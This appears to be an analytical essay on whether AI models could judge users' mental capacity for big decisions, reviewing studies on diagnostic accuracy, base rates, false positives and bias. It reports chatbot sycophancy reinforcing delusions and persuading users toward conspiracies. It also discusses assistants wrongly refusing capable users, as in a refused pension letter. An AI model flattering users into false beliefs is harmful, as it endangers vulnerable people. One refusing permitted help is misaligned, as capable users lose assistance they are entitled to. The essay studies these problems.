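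Letting people answer in their own language may help. Chen and colleagues' model was almost as accurate on structured interviews in languages such as Spanish and Korean as on English ones. But this would not help everyone whose language is unusual. *From thought to language* (van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah, 2026) compares schizophrenia with Wernicke's aphasia, which is caused by brain damage. Both can make speech hard to understand, but in aphasia the underlying problem is with language, not thought.

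Religious language carries a similar risk. Zaher and colleagues cite a study in which manic patients spoke incoherently and used many religious words. A model that had learned to associate religious words with mania might doubt the capacity of a devout user who writes that their business is in God's hands, even if that user has also budgeted for a bad summer.

If another AI polishes a user's answers, the user's capacity can be rated too low or too high. Suppose Martin and Carol had asked a writing tool to tidy their answers. Martin's "Not borrowing, my dad lost a house that way" might become "I would prefer to avoid debt", and his rating for reasoning could drop because the tool had cut his reason. Carol's "I've been shown how it turns out" might become "I am confident in the outlook", which would remove the best evidence of a problem with appreciation.

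The first of these changes fits the findings of *Voice Under Revision* (2026), in which AI rewriting of personal narratives removed causal connectives and made the text more abstract, even when the instruction was only to "rewrite". The second is more speculative, because nobody seems to have tested whether polishing hides delusions. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how polishing by four small open models affects signals such as hostility, politeness and distress. The model that edited most heavily changed 36% of each message and kept only 42% of the signal that readers use to judge hostility. It kept 86% of the signal for distress, but made calm writers seem more distressed than they were. A model that edited more lightly changed 10% and lost very little of the signal.

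An assistant cannot fully recover the information that polishing removes by learning what polished text looks like. When Chen and Chen retrained a reader on polished messages, it recovered only 39% of the lost information about hostility, because messages that had been quite different now read almost the same. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that some verbal clues to a writer's personality disappeared whichever model rewrote the text, while other clues to personal traits survived only with some models. Asking the user to reply in their own words, however messy, seems more promising than trying to reconstruct the original message.

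### The assistant's own influence

"You do realise the business could fail, don't you?" is a poor test of appreciation, because a user who wants the letter will say yes. If the same user could not answer an open question about what failure would mean for them, the leading question would have missed their lack of appreciation. Long conversations can have the same effect without any single leading question. After ten messages about business failure, Carol may have learned to write "of course there are risks". She may have taken in the information, which is the purpose of disclosure, or she may be repeating phrases that the assistant seems to respond well to. One check would be to ask her again in a new conversation, about a consequence that nobody has mentioned.

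Worse, the assistant itself may be what "showed" her how it turns out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. A model did most of the labelling, and its agreement with the researchers had a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the researchers themselves. The researchers chose these users because things had gone badly, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users, and the logs cannot establish that agreement caused the delusions.

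Experiments give better evidence that chatbots can change beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model could strengthen their belief by arguing for the theory. However, believing a conspiracy theory is not the same as having a delusion, and this model was instructed to persuade.

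*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a chatbot can adapt to a paranoid user in unhelpful ways, but because the simulation involved no humans, it can't show how real users would respond.

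If the assistant's agreement has strengthened a false belief, a low rating for appreciation may be unfair. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead a user into a false belief even if the user updates their beliefs perfectly rationally. So if Carol is certain about her sauna because an assistant has spent three weeks praising the plan, she may have reasoned well from bad evidence. Counting her belief as incapacity would then be a false positive. A false negative is the more obvious danger, since an assistant that has been agreeing with Carol is poorly placed to notice that anything is wrong. Either way, an assessor would need to read the assistant's messages as well as hers.

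### What added context can repair

Chen and colleagues tested whether more of a patient's history helps a model, using 153 patients who had attended at least twice. When the model received a patient's previous transcript and the true symptom scores from that visit, its typical error was 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 for assuming that the score had not changed. With only the current transcript, the model did worse than that assumption, and adding the previous transcript without its scores did not fix the problem. The useful addition was a trained person's earlier assessment, which an assistant may lack even if it has years of stored chats.

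Another option is to carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones in short factual notes, which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls "safety summaries". A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not capacity, so Carol's four nights without sleep would not qualify on their own.

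In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company does not give the starting rates. If these are relative gains, a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 10% to about 14%. The tests used conversations designed to be difficult. OpenAI had also trained the model to use context more carefully, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

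In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could come from very different patterns of error. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, two-thirds of the summaries might have a small flaw and score 4, or about one in six might be badly wrong and score 1, with the rest perfect in either case. The second pattern would be much worse for a note about capacity.

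A wrong note can also produce more wrong notes. Suppose Martin jokes that his sauna "literally cannot fail", and the assistant records in its summary that he denies any risk. In the next conversation, the assistant starts out doubting his capacity, takes ordinary optimism as confirmation, and writes a second note that agrees with the first. The two notes look like independent evidence, although both are based on one joke. Even an accurate note goes out of date as the user's capacity changes. Storing a dated quotation that the user can correct would be safer than storing a conclusion such as "lacks appreciation".

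Keeping summaries of conversations would probably intrude on privacy more for capacity than for self-harm. OpenAI describes its summaries as a measure for rare, high-risk situations, but a question about capacity could arise with any large decision. To build a useful baseline, a company would have to keep notes on the sleep, drinking, beliefs and finances of many people who are able to decide for themselves. Some would object, and others would become more careful about what they typed. The user with the pension mentioned four nights without sleep in passing, and might not have done so if they had known the assistant was keeping a record.

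## How language models have performed and what a sound test requires

### Court referrals in Türkiye

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to testing whether language models can judge capacity. It used the records of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had sent to one hospital for assessment. A board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, had examined each person and recommended one of five outcomes. The researchers rewrote each file as a short anonymous case without the board's conclusion. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each case along with the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code, and asked them to choose among the same five outcomes.

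The table shows how often each model chose the same outcome as the board.

| The board's recommendation | Cases | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of old age, disability or serious illness | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A legal adviser for certain transactions | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
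| Guardianship because of addiction or reckless spending | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| All cases | 234 | 193 (82.5%) | 202 (86.3%) | 186 (79.5%) |

The models' agreement with the board ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.73, which would be respectable for a human assessor. When the researchers ran every case again a month later, the models gave the same answer 94% to 97% of the time (kappa 0.87 to 0.95).

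For full guardianship, the paper's text gives a sensitivity of 0.88 to 0.94, but its breakdown by category gives 0.93 to 0.97. The breakdown is probably correct, because it adds up to the overall accuracy. The text also gives a specificity of 0.82 to 0.90, which looks too high. The models made 121 errors in total, and about two-thirds of them, roughly 80, were confusions between full guardianship and guardianship on request. Only 22 errors were missed cases of full guardianship, so at least 58 must have been recommendations of full guardianship for people whom the board had put in the request-based category. That is 58 of 240 judgments, so the average specificity could be at most about 0.76.

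These roughly 58 errors are the main weakness of the models in this study. The models classified at most 30% of the request-based cases correctly and assigned most of the rest to full guardianship. In practice, this would replace a measure people choose for themselves with one a court imposes.

Aydogan and colleagues offer two explanations and think both contribute. The models may give too much weight to diagnosis and impairment and too little to the abilities a person still has. Also, the category applies only if the person has asked for guardianship, but the written cases left this out because the court records did not reliably include it.

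The missing request explains why the models avoided the right answer, but not why they usually chose the most restrictive alternative. The results for legal advisers also support the first explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 3 of those 18 cases right even though nobody has to request a legal adviser.

Even the good results are weak evidence of what an assistant could do in a chat, because the models were given written findings from experts who had already examined these people. In the sample case that the researchers published, a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease had trouble following the forensic examiner's interview, a psychiatrist had reported impaired insight and judgment, and she had scored 17 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination. An assistant talking to Carol about her sauna would have to gather equivalent evidence itself, from text alone.

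The diagnosis alone often predicted the board's recommendation. The board recommended full guardianship for 102 of 112 people with dementia and 23 of 24 with moderate or severe intellectual disability. It recommended a legal adviser for 9 of 12 people with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of 39 people with no diagnosis. A rule that gave each of these groups its most common recommendation, and everyone else full guardianship, would have matched the board at least 78% of the time, almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

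That comparison favors the rule, because the rule relies on hindsight about these cases. The models did add some information. Adding GPT-5.2's answer to a statistical model based on dementia, age and everyday functioning raised its AUC for predicting full guardianship from 0.87 to 0.93, though an assistant rarely knows a user's diagnosis.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026) used much less text in *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*. They built a system to flag possible incapacity among 51,195 emergency patients aged 65 or over. It combines several weak signals, such as vital signs, how urgent the case seemed on arrival, and whether the patient came by ambulance. ChatGPT supplied another signal by sorting the recorded reason for each visit into "potentially lacking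 capacity", "potentially retaining capacity" or "uncertain". An algorithm then estimated each signal's reliability from how the signals agreed and disagreed, without using any correct answers.

The system had an AUC of about 0.855, which fell to 0.788 without ChatGPT's contribution. Three clinicians had read the charts of 2,000 patients to provide the correct answers for this test. They agreed that 373 patients had capacity and 335 lacked it. They left the other 1,292 as uncertain because the chart contained too little information or they disagreed, and the researchers excluded these patients from the evaluation.

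Leaving out the 65% of cases that are uncertain can make a system look far more accurate than it is. Suppose it is right about 90% of the 708 clear cases, and a proper assessment of the other 1,292 patients shows that it is right about 55% of them. Its accuracy across all 2,000 cases is then 67%.

The evaluation is also partly circular. The reason for the visit pointed to incapacity for 333 of the 335 patients whom the clinicians judged incapable and for none of the 373 whom they judged capable. The clinicians had used the reason for the visit in their own judgments, so ChatGPT was given information very close to the answer. Sandlin and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say they measured a proxy based on documentation rather than capacity at the bedside.

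The researchers set the threshold so that the system would flag no more than 15% of all patients. In the test group, it flagged 37 of the 134 patients who lacked capacity (28%) and 7 of the 150 who had it (5%). Flagging 5% of capable people may be acceptable in an emergency department, where a flag only prompts a clinician to take another look, but an AI assistant usually has no clinician to check its flags.

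### Finding disorders that are not there

Language models often over-diagnose when they read psychiatric case descriptions. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose teaching cases. GPT-4o found 77% of the correct diagnoses, but only 40% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. The researchers then broke the task into yes-or-no questions from an expert handbook, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough. With these questions, 65% of the diagnoses it gave were correct, though it found slightly fewer of the correct diagnoses (71%). This is encouraging for a capacity rubric, which also replaces one broad question with several narrow ones.

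The same group tested newer models in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (2026). Between 53% and 78% of the diagnoses were correct, depending on the model and the method. The best results came from a reasoning model that also had to compare its diagnoses in pairs and drop any that another diagnosis explained better.

Only one of the 106 cases in that study described someone with no disorder, and all four models diagnosed that person with something. The prompt had told them that every patient had at least one diagnosis, so the study can't show how often the models would diagnose healthy people without that instruction. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that Sarma expects much worse performance with real patients than with written cases.

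First-person accounts are closer to what an assistant reads. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), models recognised 98% of the cases of borderline personality disorder in such accounts, while mental health professionals recognised 67%. The study's other figures imply that roughly a quarter of the models' borderline diagnoses were wrong, compared with almost none of the professionals'. But the models missed most cases of narcissistic personality disorder. Making them more cautious about diagnosing would not fix both problems, because they would then miss even more of the narcissistic cases.

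### From ratings to a verdict

A model might rate each ability sensibly but still reach the wrong verdict from those ratings. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) tested for this problem in disability assessments. Seven models and 35 Polish physicians and psychologists read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. They rated each person's functioning on a scale from 1 to 5, then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. Neither the models' nor the experts' decisions were significantly related to their ratings.

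Wodziński and colleagues call this inconsistency, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They seem to have tested whether raters who gave lower ratings overall also granted support more often. This comparison could miss a rater who was perfectly consistent, granting support to exactly the people they rated lowest. The study could also have missed a real relationship because it included only 35 experts and three runs of each model. A better test would compare each rating with the decision about the same person.

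The study's findings about definitions are more useful. The law ties the need for care to "basic life needs", which most models, like most physicians, interpreted as things like eating, washing and dressing. Most psychologists also included communication and relationships, and they granted support more often. A model deciding whether Carol can "use or weigh" a risk would also have to interpret a vague phrase, so a test should check which meaning it uses. The models also scored higher than the experts on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, but these scores were unrelated to how well their ratings matched their decisions, so a model that writes "I may be wrong about this" isn't necessarily more reliable.

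### The same person, a different set-up

Anyone who builds a capacity judge has to choose a model, a prompt and a threshold. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) shows how much such choices can affect the results. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters. Each rated depression in the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared the ratings with the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%.

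Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC in their typical set-ups (0.81 and 0.80). In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the questionnaire, the results would be very different:

| | People flagged | Positive screens missed | People flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 1 of 30 | 51 of 70 |

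AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. If the model rates everyone two points too high, its AUC stays the same, but the number of people who cross a fixed threshold changes. A good AUC therefore would not show how many capable users a model flags as lacking capacity.

Seemingly trivial details of the set-up also had large effects. Some set-ups asked the model to answer with a letter, where A meant that a symptom was absent and D that it occurred nearly every day. Reversing the letters typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points. Lin partly corrected for this by adjusting each rater's threshold using data from 40 people whose questionnaire scores were known. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but two raters still disagreed about one person in five.

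Several of these models were small by current standards. Larger models ranked people better but were no better at flagging the right number of people, and even the largest models' results varied by tens of percentage points depending on the set-up. Aydogan and colleagues used only one prompt, so nobody knows whether rewording it would have changed their results.

### Checking a model's ratings against clinicians

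Two studies from 2026 show how to check a model's ratings against human judgment. In both, the model rates a chatbot's replies rather than the user, and neither study is about capacity.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated an automated safety test called VERA-MH. They had language models play users with varying levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation, without knowing which chatbot was involved, on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it asked about it. Their agreement with each other was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. GPT-4o then rated the same conversations with the same rubric, and its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

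This does not mean the model was better than the clinicians. A rater will usually agree more with a consensus of three people than with an individual, because the consensus is steadier. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as an additional rater with the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, practically the same as without it. Despite high overall agreement, the four models that the researchers tried as judges detected only 77% to 85% of the ratings where the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm".

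The simulated users were less successful. The researchers told each one how open to be about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. A simulated user scripted to have borderline capacity may similarly turn out to be an obvious case.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) did something similar for psychosis in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. Clinicians helped write seven yes-or-no questions about chatbots' replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. Two people without clinical training answered the questions for 64 replies, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements. Three models' agreement with the settled answers ranged from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote of the three was no better than the best model alone.

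Agreement depended heavily on the question. The best model matched the humans perfectly on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished a delusion. Rating appreciation is probably more like the second task, since both require the judge to interpret a belief instead of checking whether something is present. All the user messages described psychosis, so the study cannot show how often a model would flag delusions in messages from people who have none.

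Rating a chatbot's reply is easier than rating a user's capacity because the judge can see the whole reply. Two clinicians who disagree about whether a chatbot asked about suicide can reread its reply, but the transcript may not show whether Carol appreciates the risk to her pension.

### What a sound test would involve

No published study appears to have compared a language model's ratings of understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice, based on ordinary conversation, with a proper capacity assessment. Newer models would probably do better than many of those above, but only such a study could show how much better they would do at this task.

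A sound test should use real conversations in which people ask an assistant about decisions they face. Participants could agree in advance to share their chats and to speak to a clinician if they discuss a large decision. The conversation has to come before the clinician's capacity interview, because the interview would teach the user about the decision and improve their later answers. Recruiting only from dementia wards and university campuses would make the task too easy. Excluding everyone who cannot consent to research would remove many of the people whom the assistant most needs to recognise, so the researchers would need an ethically approved way to include them.

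A clinician should then assess the user in person about the same decision, preferably on the same day because capacity can change. The clinician should consult relatives or records where possible, but should not see the chat or the model's rating, so that the two judgments are independent. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) is a precedent for this, because its participants completed diagnostic interviews separate from the interviews that the models screened for psychiatric problems.

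Each user needs at least two assessors, because trained assessors often disagree. Researchers should keep the users whose assessors disagree. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for psychiatric decisions that have no single right answer, such as whether to admit someone to hospital against their will. Eight clinicians rated how valid each possible answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the questions on which the clinicians disagreed. Researchers studying capacity could report the model's accuracy where the assessors agree and, where they disagree, check whether the model expresses doubt or gives a confident verdict.

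The results should also include how many users the model marked "not assessed." If a model declines to rate 60 of 100 users and rates 38 of the other 40 correctly, its accuracy is 95% for the users it rated, but a developer also needs to know that it did not rate the other 60.

The study should report error rates by group, since an average can hide a serious problem. If a model wrongly flags 20% of capable users who write in a second language and 0.1% of everyone else, and second-language writers make up 5% of users, the overall rate is about 1.1%. Lamparth and colleagues wrote their questions so that researchers can change a patient's age, ethnicity or gender without changing the rest of the case, and they found that such details affected models' decisions. The same method would show whether a model treats Carol differently when she mentions that she is 78. The study also needs real users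 from each group, because this method would not show whether the model misreads people who write differently.

Finally, the researchers should fix the model version, the prompt and the threshold before they see any results. If they try 20 prompts and report the best one, some of its success will be luck. They should test an assistant that asks questions separately from one that only reads the conversation, because the two have different evidence. A developer who later changes the model or the prompt would need to repeat at least part of the test.

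### How many capable users it needs

A false positive rate of zero in a small study is weak evidence that the true rate is low. Suppose a model wrongly flags a proportion *p* of all capable users. The chance that it flags none of the *n* capable users in a study is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

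If a test on 300 capable users produces no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 capable users, again with no false positives. In the Turkish study, the board recommended no guardianship for only 34 people, so even with no false positives among them, the true rate could have been as high as about 9%.

A single false positive raises the number of users needed considerably:

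| False positives found | Capable users needed to show a rate below 1% | Capable users needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Three thousand people is therefore a minimum. If a model wrongly flagged 0.05% of capable users, half the limit, it would flag an average of 1.5 people in a sample of 3,000. The chance of flagging none would be only 22%, so the study would probably fail to show that the model met the standard. The calculation also assumes 3,000 different people. Ten chats from each of 300 people would not be equivalent, because a model that wrongly flags someone's sense of humour once will probably do so again.

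At 20 minutes each, 3,000 interviews would take 1,000 hours of assessor time, or 2,000 with two assessors per user. Telephone interviews would be cheaper, and *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* used them for the MacCAT-T, but the clinician, like the model, would be unable to see the user.

A better way to save time is to interview everyone the model flags and a random sample of the rest. If it flagged 40 of 3,000 users, clinicians might interview those 40 and 400 others, without knowing who had been flagged. This would identify nearly all the false positives with 440 interviews instead of 3,000, at least where the assessors agree.

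The random sample would be much less informative about missed cases. By the same rule, if none of the 400 lacked capacity, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or about 22 of the 2,960 people the model did not flag. To measure sensitivity, the researchers would have to recruit more people likely to lack capacity, for example through memory clinics and psychiatric services, and include both mild and severe cases. If the model flagged 80 of 100 people who lacked capacity, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 71% to 87%.

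## How often capable users would be wrongly flagged

A model could do well in a careful test and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because an assistant may have very few users who lack capacity. How often its flags are right depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate, which is the share of people assessed who lack capacity for the decision in question.

### The same model in four populations

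Out of everyone in a group, a model correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × base rate. It wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The table uses a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.90, the highest figures in the text of the Turkish court study. That specificity is probably too high, in which case the table understates how many capable users would be wrongly flagged. Only the base rate changes from row to row, and the counts are for 100,000 people.

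| Population | Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court referrals | 65.8% | 61,852 | 3,420 | 95% |
| Medical inpatients | 26% | 24,440 | 7,400 | 77% |
| Healthy older people | 2.8% | 2,632 | 9,720 | 21% |
| An assistant's users, if 0.07% lack capacity | 0.07% | 66 | 9,993 | 0.65% |

In the last row, the model wrongly flags about 150 capable people for each person it flags correctly. Better sensitivity would barely help, since even a model that caught every user who lacks capacity would have a PPV of only 0.70%. Raising specificity would help far more, bringing the PPV to 6% at 99% specificity and 40% at 99.9%. For half its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,500 capable users. To show that its error rate is this low, researchers would need to test it on about 4,500 capable users and find no false positives.

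These figures are illustrative, because error rates also change between populations. A court had some reason to doubt the capable people in the Turkish study, so they were probably harder to classify than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. A model would almost certainly flag far fewer than 10% of ordinary users. It would probably also miss more of the users who lack capacity, because a chat contains less evidence than a hospital file.

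*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill et al., 2023) argues that an AI tool can meet a lower standard in messy tasks like capacity assessment, because even well-trained humans find them difficult. That is reasonable on a hospital ward, where the tool would assess the same patients as the doctors, but it is a poor argument for using the tool on the general public. Incapacity is rarer among ordinary users, so at a clinician's error rate that is tolerable among inpatients, most flags would be wrong.

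### How many users lack capacity

Nobody knows how many users lack capacity. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users, so the same share today would be over 700,000 people.

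Showing such signs is not the same as lacking capacity, and many people who lack capacity have another condition, such as dementia or delirium. Most users are probably not making a major decision in any given week. The true base rate could be well above or below 0.07%, and it probably differs between people cashing in pensions and people asking for recipes.

The estimate also depends on a detection system that makes mistakes. If the system wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, those users would make up nearly half of the 0.07%. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected for this, but it warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on figures for such rare events, and that its estimates may change significantly.

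OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, because there is a trade-off between precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity). It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 99% sensitivity and specificity, such a test would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

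*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to rate conversations from a sample of 1.5 million on Claude.ai in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, defined as extreme vulnerability with "severely compromised capacity", such as in an acute crisis. This rate is nearly five times OpenAI's earlier figure. Combined with the error rates in the table, it gives a PPV of about 3%.

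This figure is not a rate of incapacity either, because the researchers did not test the four abilities, and a person in crisis may still be able to decide about a pension. They also counted conversations rather than people, so someone who returned ten times in a bad week could be counted ten times.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so this result is weak evidence of how well the model identifies severe cases.

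The base rate may also be changing. In conversations that users had submitted with feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that warning signs, including vulnerability, seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether users had changed or different people were giving feedback. A developer who measures PPV would therefore need to measure it again later.

### Repeated checks

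An assistant would probably check each user more than once. Suppose it checks every week with a specificity of 99.9%. If errors are independent from one check to the next, it would wrongly flag about 5% of capable users at least once a year (1 − 0.999^52). If it checked ten conversations a week for each user, that would rise to about 41%.

To keep the share of capable users wrongly flagged over a year below 1%, an assistant that checks weekly could wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,200 each week.

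In practice, errors would tend to recur for the same users. A user whose deadpan humour confuses the model once will probably confuse it again, and a mistaken note carried between conversations would have the same effect. Among 100,000 capable users, the model would make about 5,200 wrong flags a year whether or not errors recurred this way. If errors were independent, they would affect about 5,070 people, nearly all of them once. At the extreme, they would all fall on the same 100 people, who would each be flagged every week and would find the assistant practically useless.

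Requiring two flags before acting would remove most errors that occur independently in each check, but few that the model repeats. The models in the Turkish study nearly always gave the same answer when researchers ran the cases again, so running a model twice on the same text adds little. A second check is more useful if it includes new evidence, such as the user's answer to a question.

OpenAI already repeatedly predicts whether users are under 18. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses signals such as the topics people discuss and the times of day they use the service. A new prediction can move an adult into the teen version even if they gave their date of birth when they signed up. The company acknowledges that the system is not perfect. An adult can correct a mistake with a selfie or government ID, after which OpenAI stops predicting their age.

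Capacity depends on the decision and the time, so no document can prove it permanently. A capable user who clears up one wrong flag could get another the following week.

### What a wrong flag does to a capable user

Suppose the assistant wrongly flags Martin and refuses to draft his letter. He can write to the pension provider himself, but if the assistant stops helping before it explains the tax, he may never learn that splitting the withdrawal would save him over £4,000.

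A capable user who is wrongly flagged may also feel insulted. When OpenAI's age prediction put adults in the teen version of ChatGPT, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many were bothered less by the extra click than by being misread by a chatbot and having to give more personal details to correct it. The article covers complaints, so it doesn't show how common this reaction was. But most adults would probably mind more if an assistant doubted their ability to make their own decisions than if it mistook them for a teenager.

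Martin might not mention next time that he hasn't slept. If other users also learn that mentioning poor sleep, drinking or a diagnosis leads to a refusal, those who lack capacity may hide these things too. The assistant would then have less evidence about the people it most needs to recognise, so wrongly flagging capable users could cause it to miss more users who lack capacity.

A wrong flag could do the most harm if the company tells someone else about it. For self-harm alerts, OpenAI limits this risk by warning users that it may notify their chosen contact and by leaving chat details out of the message. It acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. OpenAI also notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

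Neither policy covers capacity, but a similar alert about Martin could do lasting damage. If his brother heard that an AI system had flagged Martin as possibly unable to handle money, he might start to doubt Martin's ability, and a later correction might not change his mind. A partner who wanted control of Martin's money could use the alert to argue for taking over.

Hospital patients face some of the same risks. *Capacity reconceptualized from assessment tool to clinical intervention* argues that challenging a patient's capacity is a significant medical intervention with its own side effects. Doctors should first weigh the harms and benefits, and try to avoid a challenge that is unlikely to change the treatment. By the same principle, an assistant has no reason to test Martin's capacity if it would give him the same information and the same letter whatever it concluded.

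### Who gets the wrong flags

Hospital doctors question some patients' capacity more often than others'. *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations* (2023) examined 181 requests at one American hospital for a psychiatrist to assess a patient's capacity. Black patients accounted for 43% of the requests but only 18% of admissions, and Hispanic patients for 26% of requests and 21% of admissions. Relative to admissions, requests were about 3.4 times as common for Black patients as for everyone else. The psychiatrists reached a conclusion about 130 patients and found that 95 of them lacked capacity, a proportion that did not differ by race.

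One explanation is that doctors applied the same standard to everyone, and more of the Black patients lacked capacity, perhaps because more of them had delirium. Another is that the psychiatrists shared the biases of the doctors who made the requests. The doctors may also have overlooked incapacity in white patients.

Under any of these explanations, capable Black patients were more likely to face an unnecessary assessment. Suppose doctors question the capacity of 3.4% of Black patients and 1% of other patients, and 27% of those they question in each group turn out to have capacity, as in this study. Then about 0.9% of Black patients and 0.3% of other patients are assessed unnecessarily. Auditing only the verdicts would not reveal this difference, so a developer should also record whose capacity an assistant questions.

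Evidence from London is weaker. In *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity*, Black patients made up 59.3% of psychiatric admissions with a capacity assessment and 30.6% of those without one. However, most of the assessed patients were in psychiatric intensive care, so ward type may explain much of the difference. The paper also gives the number of assessed admissions as 453 in one place and 243 in another, so there is some doubt about which percentage belongs to the assessed group.

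Poor communication may explain part of the disparity. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that doctors often overestimate how well patients, especially Black patients, understand health information. A patient who gets a confusing explanation may give confused answers, which the doctor then mistakes for incapacity. MacIntyre and colleagues also criticise the practice of treating little education or a language barrier as a risk factor for incapacity, when the method of assessment may be at fault.

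They warn that AI could perpetuate or magnify these biases, but also suggest using it to check doctors' requests for bias. This could work in a hospital, where the doctor chooses whom to question and the software reviews the pattern. In a chat, the assistant chooses whom to question, so someone else would have to review its choices.

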